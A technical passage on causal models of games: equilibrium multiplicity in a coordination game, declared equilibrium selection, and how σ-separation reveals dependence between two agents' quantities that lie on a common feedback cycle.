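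In the coordination game, q also rises with p. For λ up to 1, (½, ½) is the only solution. For λ above 1, there are three solutions. At λ = 2, both players choose 1 with probability 0.02 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0.98 in the third. The problem of several equilibria therefore returns when players respond sharply enough to payoffs.

In *Equilibrium Causal Games*, the equilibrium is unique if the best responses within each feedback loop form a contraction. Otherwise, the modeller can declare which equilibrium the players reach for each value of the noise. The declared equilibrium must depend measurably on the noise and be locally unique, which the paper checks with a matrix of derivatives.

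A declared selection is enough to predict the effects of interventions, but not to read independences from the graph. The paper uses σ-separation for that, and its proof requires the SCM to be simple. A selection rule can create dependence that no arrow shows. Suppose pairs of players in two towns each play the coordination game with λ = 2, and the selection rule uses a noise term in one town's payoffs to choose the same equilibrium for both towns. The towns' choices are then dependent, although no path in the graph connects them.

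Where equilibria are unique, σ-separation can expose a mistake. In the paper's example, two agents choose quantities

q1 = θ1 − ½·q2 + e1

q2 = θ2 − ½·q1 + e2

where θ1 and θ2 are observed conditions and e1 and e2 are independent noise terms with equal variance. A modeller who draws only the arrows θ1 → q1 and θ2 → q2 would conclude that q1 and q2 are independent given θ1 and θ2. Their partial correlation is in fact −0.8. In the correct graph, q1 and q2 lie on a common cycle, so no set of variables σ-separates them.

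The example assumes that each agent responds to the quantity the other actually chooses, including its noise. If both chose simultaneously, each knowing θ1, θ2 and only its own noise, each could respond only to the other's average quantity, so q1 and q2 would be independent given θ1 and θ2. A mechanised game represents this case with a cycle between the two decision rules and no arrow between the quantities. A modeller therefore has to find out what the agents observe before deciding where to put the cycle.
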